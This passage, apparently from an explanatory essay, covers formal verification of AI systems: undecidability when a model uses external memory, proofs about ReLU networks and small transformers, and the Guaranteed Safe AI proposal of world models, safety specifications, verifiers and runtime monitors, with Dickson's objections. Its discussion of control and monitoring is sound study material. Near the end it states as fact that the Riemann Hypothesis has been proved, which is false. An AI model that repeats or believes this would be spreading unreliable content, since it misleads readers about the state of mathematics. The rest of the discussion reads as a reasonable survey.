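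The number of possible prompts is also no longer finite if the model can read and write an unlimited external memory. With the memory as its tape, the model can act as a Turing machine. If it will run any program it finds there, some questions are undecidable even for one fixed agent. For example, no algorithm can determine, for every possible task D, whether the agent will ever send an email when given D. Actual storage is finite, but it has far too many possible states to search exhaustively.

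A proof can still succeed where a search can't. Suppose an agent can affect files only through a set of commands, none of which deletes or overwrites anything. Then no sequence of prompts and notes leads to a lost file. The same kind of argument settled most of the Busy Beaver machines. The proof is short because it depends on the commands and not on the model's weights.

### Proofs about the weights

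Some properties can't be enforced from outside, and for these a verifier has to analyse the network's own arithmetic. Many networks consist of weighted sums and a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Here is a tiny network with one input x, which can be any number from 0 to 3:

**y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)**

Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1. The verifier can't try every x, since there are infinitely many. If it tracks only ranges, it finds that the first term lies between 0 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2, so y lies between −2 and 3. That range is too wide to prove the specification. The verifier can then split the problem into two cases. If x is at most 1, the second term is 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is greater than 1, y equals x − (x − 1), which is exactly 1. Both cases meet the specification,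 so the proof is complete.

Each ReLU may double the number of cases. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a specification is NP-complete, so a fast method for all such networks would also be a fast method for satisfiability. Their tool, Reluplex, still verified several properties of experimental collision-avoidance networks for drones. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which allows up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Reluplex avoided checking nearly all of these cases by splitting a ReLU only when necessary.

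Later tools combine range calculations with selective splitting and can prove properties of image classifiers with millions of parameters. They usually prove only that no change below a certain size to one particular picture will alter the network's label, which is much narrower than proving that the network never errs. Each picture needs its own proof, and the proof does not establish that the original label was right.

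Transformers are harder to verify because they multiply computed quantities by each other and use exponentials, so the ranges of possible values widen quickly from layer to layer. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved minimum accuracies for very small transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, there are only 64^4 prompts (about 16.8 million), so a computer can try them all. To find shorter proofs, the researchers had to work out how the network compares the numbers, and these proofs tended to guarantee a lower accuracy.

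As far as is publicly known, nobody has used a commercial language model's weights to prove a comparable guarantee about its replies. Better methods may narrow this gap, since NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases and the collision-avoidance networks turned out to be manageable. But better methods wouldn't specify what counts as a correct reply to every prompt, and that specification is missing for the same reasons that applied to refund policies.

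### Guaranteed safe AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro want powerful AI systems to come with proofs that they meet safety requirements, and since engineers would design the systems to be verifiable, they don't regard the halting problem as an obstacle. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper with Tegmark and Omohundro among its seventeen authors, describe a family of such approaches. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the paper, summarizes their three parts:

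- a world model, which describes what may happen as a result of each output;
- a safety specification, which states what must or must not happen;
- a verifier, which checks that the AI's outputs meet the specification according to the world model.

In this design, the AI's outputs must pass through a verification layer before they can affect the world. The layer's specification covers physical events as well as text.

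For example, suppose an AI decides each minute whether to heat a tank of water, which must never get hotter than 50 degrees. According to the world model, the water warms by 1 to 3 degrees a minute with the heater on and never warms with it off. The thermometer may be wrong by up to 1 degree. The verifier allows heating only when the thermometer shows 46 or less, so the water is at most 47 degrees when heating starts and at most 50 a minute later. If the water starts at 50 or below, it therefore never exceeds 50, whatever the AI proposes.

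The world model has to include everything that can happen, just as a sound abstract interpretation includes every value a variable can take, but it doesn't need to predict the exact temperature. The defence of the position paper calls this a sound overapproximation. The dispute about the programme is largely about whether anyone can build one for the situations that matter.

### Objections about the physical world

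The defence is mainly a response to Andrew Dickson, who argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't make the software fail. By one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in a Mars mission.

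The supporters agree that every guarantee is relative to a model, but reply that the model can leave much unspecified and still support a useful proof, as in the tank example. They also recommend a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a simpler backup system if the two differ. A critic, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, says that monitoring would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. That seems wrong, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor tests whether it is. But the monitor may detect a fault too late. If a faulty heater warms the water from 47 to 51 degrees in one minute, the water has already passed the limit by the time the monitor reacts.

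Dickson also accuses the programme of promising a zero failure rate. Its supporters answer that a proof can put an upper limit on a probability, for example by showing that the chance of overheating is at most 1 per cent. A guarantee can also cover only a short period, after which the system shuts down unless the verifier approves it again. Alternatively, the verifier can check only that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety after the AI's next step. This is much easier than predicting everything the AI will do later.

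The same critic thinks it is absurd to claim that anyone can build sound models that still rule out some outcomes. In the tank example, if engineers are so unsure of the heater that the world model allows the temperature to rise by up to 60 degrees a minute, the model is very likely sound, but the verifier will never let the AI heat the water. Measurements and physics give much tighter limits for heaters and aircraft, but Dickson doubts that anything similar is possible for the most serious threats.

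One of his examples is a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that its products can't harm people. Predicting what a new virus does to a human body would require simulating the body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. The starting data are also missing. A map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

One reply is that Dickson's specification is unnecessarily ambitious. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a machine that can't make certain pathogens. A checker could enforce this by comparing each requested sequence with a list. This restricted guarantee would be valuable, but it wouldn't stop a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed. Omohundro also argues that known physics completely describes everyday events. Even if it does, nobody can calculate a cell's behaviour from particle physics,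 and engineers rely instead on approximations they have tested for particular uses.

People are harder to model than cells. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* says that its approach is meant for AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. A reader of the paper asks how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. This may be the most serious objection to applying the approach to chatbots. A world model that allowed for every possible reaction to a sentence would include disastrous ones, so the verifier would have to block nearly everything. Leaving some reactions out would require evidence that no one ever reacts in those ways.

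Dickson's last point is that a proof about a design doesn't establish that a particular machine follows that design. The wiring may differ, or a website may be running a different program. Anyone can recheck the proof by reasoning alone, but confirming that the machine matches the design requires inspecting it.

### What the programme has produced

The supporters cite existing uses of such methods in aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles, where the verified systems have narrow tasks. As of late 2026, no public result comes close to proving that a general-purpose AI system is safe in the real world.

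The clearest progress has been in writing proofs. Dickson expected AI to help with this, but not to help soon enough with modelling the world. Omohundro cited experts who thought that language models would prove theorems as well as a person with a PhD by 2026, and predicted that safety applications would follow quickly. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis exceeds what those experts forecast.

The applications so far are mostly in software, where the world model is a description of a programming language and a processor. AI provers now work on cryptographic code, and one otherwise doubtful reader of the defence thinks better software security could make part of the programme worthwhile. LLM2Cert applies the same basic design to physical systems, but its proofs assume the equations of motion are correct, so engineers still have to check whether a real robot follows them.
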